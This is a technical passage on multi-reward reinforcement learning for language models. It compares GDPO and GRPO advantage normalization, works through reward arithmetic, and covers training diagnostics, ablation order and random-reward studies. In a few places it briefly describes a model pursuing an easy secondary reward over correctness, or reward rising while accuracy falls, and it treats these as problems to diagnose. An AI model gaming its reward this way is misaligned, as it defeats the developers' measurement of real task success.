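Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, train models to summarize an image as a short list of facts before answering. A correct answer earns more if the list is shorter, and a wrong one earns nothing. The incentive to shorten the list starts at zero and grows during training. Ye and colleagues instead reward a caption for good language only if its length is within a set range relative to a reference caption.

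The main drawback of conditioning a secondary reward on correctness is that the model gets no signal from that reward on problems it always fails. This is a problem when the reward is for a format that the verifier needs to find an answer at all, but it is an advantage when the reward is for brevity.

### Code with three rewards

In the last set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. One version used the share of tests passed and a conditioned length reward, which required passing every test. The other added a reward of 1 for code that ran without errors. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

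| Rewards and method | Tests passed | Over 4,000 tokens | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards, GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three rewards, GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

GDPO matched or beat GRPO on every average. But adding the third reward lowered GDPO's share of tests passed by more than a percentage point, and it no longer led GRPO on that measure. Step 1 scales each reward that varies to the same spread, so a new reward with the same weight has as much influence as correctness. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, correctness accounts for only $1/K$ of the variance of the advantages.

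### When a rare slip outweighs correctness

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation makes rare events expensive. Suppose 15 of 16 responses follow a format rule and one breaks it. The mean is 15/16, the standard deviation is 0.242, and the one response gets

$$\frac{0 - 15/16}{0.242} = -3.87$$

while each of the others gets +0.26. If half the group is correct, correctness contributes only ±1. At equal weights, a correct response with the format slip ends up at −2.87, and a wrong response in the right format at −0.74. Training pushes the correct solution down almost four times as hard as the wrong one.

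If only one response in a group of $G$ violates the rule, its normalized advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −2.65 for 8 responses and −5.57 for 32. This may explain why GDPO kept nearly every response under the length target, because each violation was penalized heavily once violations were rare. Such a heavy penalty is useful for a rule with no exceptions, but harmful if the violation is a stray foreign word in an otherwise correct solution.

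The table below compares the three methods for a secondary reward with a weight of 0.1. Each entry gives the difference in advantage between earning and missing the secondary reward, then the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer. GDPO's values are from before the batch step.

| Group | Add, then group-std | Mean-only | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, half earn the secondary reward | 2, – | 0.1, – | 0.2, – |
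| Half correct, half earn it | 0.2, 2 | 0.1, 1 | 0.2, 2 |
| Half correct, 15 of 16 earn it | 0.2, 2 | 0.1, 1 | 0.4, 2 |

Summing the rewards and then dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves the ten-to-one ratio in every mixed group, but when correctness is constant, the weights no longer control the size of the advantage. GDPO keeps that control, but its ratio shifts with how rare each outcome is. Only the mean-only advantage preserves the specified ratio in every group, even when it is divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

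A limit on GDPO's weights can at least protect the ranking. After normalization, the difference between earning and missing a reward of 0 or 1 is smallest when half the group earns it, at 2, and largest when all but one do, at $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. With a correctness weight of 1, a correct response always stays ahead of a wrong one if the weights of all other such rewards add up to less than

$$\frac{2\sqrt{G-1}}{G}$$

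This is 0.66 for groups of 8, 0.48 for 16 and 0.35 for 32. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the normalized rewards with a similar guarantee: no secondary reward can lift a response that scores poorly on the main reward above one that scores well. But its last step divides by the group's standard deviation. If all responses in a group are equally correct, any remaining difference in secondary rewards would then be scaled back up to full size.

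Normalizing each reward separately also amplifies small differences more often than GRPO does. If half the responses in a group contain 2% foreign words and the rest contain none, GRPO turns the 0.02 difference in reward into a large advantage only when correctness is the same for every response. GDPO turns it into ±1 whether or not correctness varies, before applying the weight. It also amplifies the noise from a grader whose scores barely differ, so that grader's weight has to be small.

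### Independent comparisons

Several groups outside NVIDIA report gains from GDPO. Chen and colleagues found it about 2% more accurate on average than GRPO in visual reasoning. Ye and colleagues found it better than GRPO for captions, with graded scores for accuracy, completeness and language. For image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of two rewards was extremely hard to tune because their scales were very different. GDPO raised both rewards, whereas training on either one alone lowered the other.

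Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained without known answers by rewarding both agreement among sampled answers and the model's own confidence. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, accuracy fell, and the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Normalizing each reward separately fixed the imbalance, but training still degraded around step 240 until they added a penalty on certain tokens.

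In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and one for speed. They normalized the two rewards separately, and removing this step made training noisier and slower and lowered the peak reward. They also observed that when every response in a group is wrong, only the speed reward distinguishes the responses, which separate normalization can't prevent. Their method therefore discards groups without a correct response.

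Two reports are negative. Wang tested a GDPO-style version that limited the prediction term to its written weight. It avoided the collapse, but in a final test of 140 games its two runs succeeded 27.9% and 32.1% of the time, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the term. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, summarizes four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward that added the secondary terms only for correct answers. The first had five rewards, and the book attributes its failure to a diluted correctness signal. Two of the others crashed or ran out of memory, so the four results are weaker evidence against GDPO than their number suggests.

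GDPO's gains come mostly from tasks where every reward measures something the developer wants and the scales differ widely. It failed on tasks where success was rare or the secondary rewards were only a means to success. None of the studies reporting gains compares GDPO with a mean-only advantage on rescaled rewards, which would show whether the benefit comes from normalizing each reward separately or just from putting the rewards on a common scale.

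### Choosing a method

1. Put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then choose the weights as exchange rates. A weight of 0.1 means that the developer would give up one correct answer for ten brief ones, and no more.
2. For each secondary reward, decide whether it has any value in a wrong answer. Brevity usually has none, so it should depend on correctness. A format that the verifier needs does have value, and a small unconditional reward suits it better.
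3. If the rewards are exact and their scales are known, subtract the group's mean and divide by nothing or by the standard deviation of the batch. If the model then fails to learn a secondary reward, raise that reward's weight.
4. If the software has to divide by the group's standard deviation, filter groups by accuracy instead of total reward. In the remaining mixed groups, the exchange rate holds.
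5. Use separate normalization when the rewards come from graders whose scales are unknown or drift during training, or when a weighted sum has proved impossible to tune. Set the weights in the training software and not inside the reward functions, and keep their sum below the limit for the group size.
6. Before adding another reward under separate normalization, reduce the weights of the existing secondary rewards, or correctness will lose influence with each addition.
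7. If the model pursues an easy reward at the expense of correctness even at a low weight, add a condition before lowering the weight further.

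## Checking the numbers before and during a training run

A developer can catch many reward mistakes before training by scoring one invented group of responses by hand and comparing the result with what the software returns. Other mistakes appear only during the run, and only if the software logs the right quantities. After the run, the developer still has to check whether the changed number caused the difference in results.

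### Scoring one group by hand

Suppose a model answers the same problem eight times. Three responses are correct, with lengths of 4,096, 10,240 and 18,432 tokens. Four are wrong, with lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 12,288 and 17,408 tokens. The last reaches the 20,480-token limit after closing its reasoning tags but before giving an answer. All eight are well-formed and use only one language.

Scoring them under four published recipes takes a few assumptions:

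- *DeepSeek-R1* adds accuracy and format, which count here as 0 or 1 each. Its limit was at least 32,768 tokens, so the last response would have continued in DeepSeek's own run. Here it counts as wrong.
- *Kimi k1.5* gives no weight for its length reward. The example assumes 0.2.
- For *DAPO*, the example uses the graded penalty without masking.
- Dr. GRPO needs no assumption, since it scores only correctness.

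Each cell gives the reward first and the advantage second.

| Response | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 (weight 0.2 assumed) | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,096 | 2, +1.29 | 1.08, +0.72 | 1, +1.38 | 1, +0.63 |
| Correct, 10,240 | 2, +1.29 | 1.01, +0.66 | 1, +1.38 | 1, +0.63 |
| Correct, 18,432 | 2, +1.29 | 0.92, +0.57 | 0.5, +0.91 | 1, +0.63 |
| Wrong, 2,048 | 1, −0.77 | 0, −0.35 | −1, −0.50 | 0, −0.38 |
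| Wrong, 6,144 | 1, −0.77 | 0, −0.35 | −1, −0.50 | 0, −0.38 |
| Wrong, 12,288 | 1, −0.77 | −0.01, −0.37 | −1, −0.50 | 0, −0.38 |
| Wrong, 17,408 | 1, −0.77 | −0.07, −0.42 | −1.25, −0.73 | 0, −0.38 |
| Truncated, 20,480 | 1, −0.77 | −0.10, −0.45 | −2, −1.44 | 0, −0.38 |

The values differ in size between columns mainly because DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO divide by the group's standard deviation, and Adam cancels most of that difference. The ratios within a column matter more. DAPO pushes the truncated response down 2.9 times as hard as a short wrong one. That ratio is 1.3 in Kimi's column and 1 in the other two.

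These are advantages per response, before the loss spreads them over tokens. The next table includes the length divisor and gives each response's share of the total push, found by adding up the weights on all its tokens. A minus sign means a downward push.

| Response | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,096 | 17% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Correct, 10,240 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
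| Correct, 18,432 | 17% | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| Wrong, 2,048 | −10% | −2% | −1% | −2% |
| Wrong, 6,144 | −10% | −5% | −3% | −5% |
| Wrong, 12,288 | −10% | −10% | −7% | −11% |
| Wrong, 17,408 | −10% | −17% | −14% | −15% |
| Truncated, 20,480 | −10% | −21% | −33% | −18% |

DeepSeek-R1 gives the three correct responses the largest total push, equal for all three. Its largest push per token is on the shortest wrong answer, where each token gets ten times the weight of a token in the truncated response. Kimi k1.5 gives the shortest correct response the largest advantage, but the longest correct response gets the largest total push because it has 4.5 times as many tokens. Dr. GRPO also gives the longest correct response the largest total push. Under DAPO, a third of the update goes into making the truncated response less likely.

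The DeepSeek-R1 column assumes that each response's loss is divided by that response's length, as in DeepSeek's earlier GRPO paper. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* omits this division, and if the training code followed it exactly, the shares would equal Dr. GRPO's.

It also helps to recompute the advantages after small changes to the example. If the truncated response had not closed its reasoning tags, its reward under DeepSeek-R1's scheme would be 0 instead of 1. The advantages would become +1.13 for correct responses, −0.38 for wrong ones and −1.89 for the truncated one. The format reward would then act as an overlong penalty, which a developer might not expect from its name.

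If all eight responses are instead marked wrong, DeepSeek-R1 and Dr. GRPO give each one an advantage of zero, and DAPO's accuracy filter discards the group. Kimi's length reward still gives the responses different advantages, from +0.03 for the short ones to −0.07 for the longest. These are small compared with the +0.72 in the first table, but combining the length reward with group-std normalization would change them to +0.81 and −1.72.

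The same eight responses make a good automatic test of the reward code. If DeepSeek-R1's advantages are +1.21 and −0.72 instead of +1.29 and −0.77, the software is dividing by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, which is harmless. If a wrong answer gets a positive advantage, or the 18,432-token correct response scores below a short wrong one, the weights need fixing before training starts.

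### What to log

The average total reward is the curve most developers watch first, and it can mislead. *DAPO* reports that the reward rose steadily in most of its experiments, but that the final training reward often showed little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. (This is the same book that reported the four unsuccessful GDPO variants. Its runs used one or a few GPUs.)

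A more useful log contains

- **each reward term separately**, before weighting, with its average and its typical standard deviation within a group. The weight times that standard deviation approximates the term's influence in mixed groups.
- **the share of zero-variance groups**, with all-correct and all-wrong groups counted apart, because the first kind calls for harder problems and the second for easier ones.
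- **the share of groups that differ only in secondary rewards**, meaning that correctness is the same for every response but the total reward isn't.
- **the truncation rate**, along with a few truncated responses to read, since a rate alone can't distinguish unfinished reasoning from endless repetition.
- **the lengths of correct and wrong answers apart**, measured on a fixed set of problems.
- **accuracy on held-out problems**, with the hard ones reported separately.

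The third item is easy to overlook and takes little compute. Suppose a batch has 48 groups. In 18 of them, some responses are correct and some are wrong. In 24, the responses are all correct or all wrong but earn different length rewards. In the other 6, all rewards are equal. The average reward looks normal, but 24 of the 42 groups with nonzero advantages, or 57%, train the model only on length. Group-std normalization makes their advantages about as large as those in the groups with mixed correctness. A developer who counts zero-variance groups by total reward would find only 6 and see no problem.

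Length needs to be read together with held-out accuracy. *DAPO* reports that average length can stagnate or even fall for considerable periods of a run, and therefore uses both measures to judge whether the run is deteriorating.

Many developers also log entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy means responses to a problem are nearly identical, so groups rarely contain both right and wrong answers. Very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition. *DAPO* recommends a slow rise in entropy, but Khatri and colleagues saw it fall in all their experiments, including the successful ones. Two of their runs, with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, had nearly the same entropy at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results on other benchmarks. Entropy is therefore useful for detecting collapse, but it is a poor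 basis for choosing between two healthy runs.

### From symptom to remedy

Verma pairs warning signs with the first things to check. If the reward is zero, the developer should look at the variance within groups, the code that extracts answers, and the format reward. If the reward rises while test results fall, the developer should first inspect the separate reward terms. The table below extends this approach to the numbers a developer can set. In the table, $p$ is the pass rate, and λ is the penalty for a wrong answer when declining earns 0.

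| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | The verifier can't find the answers, or the problems are too hard | Read 50 responses. If correct answers are there, fix the extraction or add a format bonus of 0.1. If not, use easier problems, or for code the share of tests passed |
| Total reward rises, held-out accuracy doesn't | A secondary reward supplies the increase | Pay that reward only for correct answers, then try half the weight |
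| Cutting a secondary weight has no effect | Division by the group's standard deviation cancels it | Filter groups by accuracy, or subtract only the mean |
| Wrong answers get longer, correct ones don't | The loss averages over each response's own tokens | Divide by the group's total tokens or by a constant |
| All answers get longer, accuracy stays flat | Habits from hard problems spread to easy ones, or text follows the answer | Require the response to end after its answer, then add a length reward for correct answers with a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 |
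| Truncation rate rises past 10% | The limit is too tight, or responses repeat without ending | For unfinished reasoning, raise the limit by half. For repetition, deduct over the last fifth of the limit |
| Short wrong answers multiply on hard problems | The overlong penalty lifts them above the group's mean | Keep the largest deduction below (gap between correct and wrong) × $p$ / (truncation rate) |
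| The model declines almost everything | λ is too high for its accuracy | Lower λ below $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at 50% accuracy |
| Most groups are all correct | The problems have become too easy | Remove problems with a pass rate of 90% or more, and refill the batch |
| Accuracy falls only on hard problems | The pressure to be brief is too strong | Halve the length weight and return to an earlier version of the model |
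| Responses to a problem become nearly identical | The upper clip leaves rare tokens little room to grow | Raise its edge from 1.2 to about 1.28 |

The last row is the only one that doesn't concern a reward or its normalization, and its value needs to be chosen carefully. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper clip increased the performance at which their DAPO runs would level off, but raising it past an optimum lowered that performance. They set the upper clip to 1.26.

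Several of these remedies are based only on the arithmetic, and no controlled experiment supports the specific values. A developer who applies three of them at once may well fix the run, but won't know which one fixed it.

### Why the order of additions matters

*DAPO* includes a table of AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-32B after training. Each row adds one technique to all those in the rows above it.

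| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + masking truncated responses | 36 | 6 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 | 2 |
| + graded overlong penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

DeepSeek's own run on the same base model scored 47, so the full recipe did better than the run it was meant to reproduce. Each gain in the last column depends on what the recipe already contained, so the column doesn't show that dynamic sampling matters eight times as much as token-level loss.

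The gain that a ladder attributes to a technique can depend on the order in which techniques are added. In a hypothetical example, two techniques solve much the same problem. The first alone raises the score from 30 to 36, the second alone raises it to 35, and the two together raise it to 37. A ladder that starts with the first technique attributes six points to it and one to the second. A ladder that starts with the second attributes five points to it and two to the first. Conversely, a technique may have no effect until another is in place.

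DAPO adds five techniques one at a time, and three of them (masking, a graded penalty and token-level loss) change how training treats very long responses. Token-level loss came after the other two, so its one-point gain may understate what it would do for plain GRPO. Masking came first, so its measured gain may include improvement that the graded penalty could have produced. This is consistent with verl's guide, which notes that the best run left masking out.

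Five techniques allow 32 combinations, and the ladder tests six of them. Eight more runs would be enough to answer most of the practical questions. The ladder already has one run that adds a single technique to plain GRPO and one that removes a single technique from the finished recipe. Four new runs would add each of the other techniques to plain GRPO by itself, and four would remove each of the others from the finished recipe. If a technique helps in both positions, the order in which the techniques were added is unlikely to explain its gain.

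The scores in the table are also noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one point is less than a third of a problem. *DAPO* averages 32 runs of the test, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but still leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 points in each score. The table gives only one score per recipe, although the paper says that minor changes in data or settings can grow into substantial differences during training. So the one-point gain could be zero, though the eight-point gain is probably real.

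Small tests can reverse a ranking. Verma's ranking from 36 samples changed when the evaluation included 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500.

### When random rewards also work

Even a large, repeatable gain doesn't prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the reward. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers. On Llama and OLMo2 models, the random rewards helped little or did harm, and on AIME 2025 most of the gain disappeared.

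This shouldn't happen according to the policy gradient formula. A coin-toss reward is independent of the response, so every response's advantage is zero on average and the updates should cancel out over time. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

**Clipping.** The usual upper limit of 1.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. This restricts increases for unlikely tokens, which is why DAPO raises the limit. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards can therefore take full upward effect only on tokens that were already likely. Shao and colleagues argued that this strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in a code-like style that suits mathematics.

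Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Under random rewards, clipping lowers the model's entropy, which makes it more deterministic, but they find that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report similar gains on Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to the mismatch between random rewards and true correctness, which they say does less damage in a stronger model.

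**Memorized test problems.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random rewards, and even rewards for incorrect answers, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse. Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining, according to the paper. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

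A base model can score badly because the prompt doesn't suit it, and almost any training may repair that. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the question, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Dropping Qwen's template therefore raised the score by 18.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. This shows that a gain of that size can come from a bad starting prompt. It doesn't show that the random-reward gain was only a recovery from a bad template, because the studies may have used different prompts.

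*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the newest reply, uses the effect as a measuring tool. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on inputs made of random tokens, with and without added instructions for solving a mathematics problem. The outcomes of the two versions differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper interprets this to mean that the instructions elicit useful behavior the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

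The question remains open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points in the original comparison depended on the rewards being correct, so two sensible reward schemes could look equally good on that model and benchmark for reasons unrelated to either scheme. Testing on a second model family and on problems published after the model's training data was collected makes this less likely.

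For a more direct check, the developer can do a control run that shuffles the correctness scores among the responses in each group and changes nothing else. Each group keeps its pass rate, so the normalizer produces the same set of advantages and the same number of zero-variance groups, but the advantages no longer depend on correctness. Rewarding correctness therefore can't explain any gains in the shuffled run. Assigning scores by coin toss is a looser control because it gives almost every group a mix of correct and incorrect scores.

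### Comparing fitted curves

A comparison also depends on when it stops. One setting may learn quickly and level off early, while another learns slowly and ends higher. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting a curve to each run and comparing the curves instead of two final scores:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and $R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems. $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling it approaches during training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

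Two of their runs show why the distinction matters. The standard recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.610, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 and a $B$ of 1.92. With a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768, the values were 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30 (an assumed value), the formula gives

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
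| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Anyone who stopped at 4,000 or 16,000 GPU-hours would have picked the smaller batch. Under the same assumption, the curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A reward setting could produce the same pattern, for instance a length reward that speeds up early training but lowers the performance ceiling.

The procedure is simple enough to copy:

1. Set aside 1,000 training problems, and every 100 steps sample 16 responses to each.
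2. Ignore roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve.
3. Try ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined with 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$. For each pair find the best $B$, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error.
4. Fit the curve on the first half of the run and check that it predicts the second half.

The fourth step is the most important check because a flexible curve can match almost any points used to fit it. The choice of formula also matters. When fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0. The curve above predicted 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

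Khatri and colleagues based their 0.02 margin of error on three runs of the same recipe, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015. When two settings have the same ceiling within this margin, they set both ceilings to the average, refit and compare $B$. By this measure, CISPO, the loss they chose for their recipe, was more efficient than DAPO's loss (2.01 compared with 1.77), although the two ended at about the same level.

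They also tested techniques by adding them to a basic recipe and later by removing them from the finished one. The results confirm that a technique's effect depends heavily on the rest of the recipe. Adding higher numerical precision in the output layer early on raised the performance ceiling considerably, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model. They kept it because it helped a larger model and made other losses more stable.

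The method has two drawbacks. First, the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so improvement on them doesn't guarantee improvement on other kinds of problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising. Second, each of the longer comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours, far more than most developers can devote to testing a single weight.

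With a smaller budget, a developer can still train each setting three times with different random seeds and compare the averages at several points in the run. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.8 points. A one-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the reward. A three-point gap that persists or widens during training is much stronger evidence, provided it doesn't also appear in the shuffled control.
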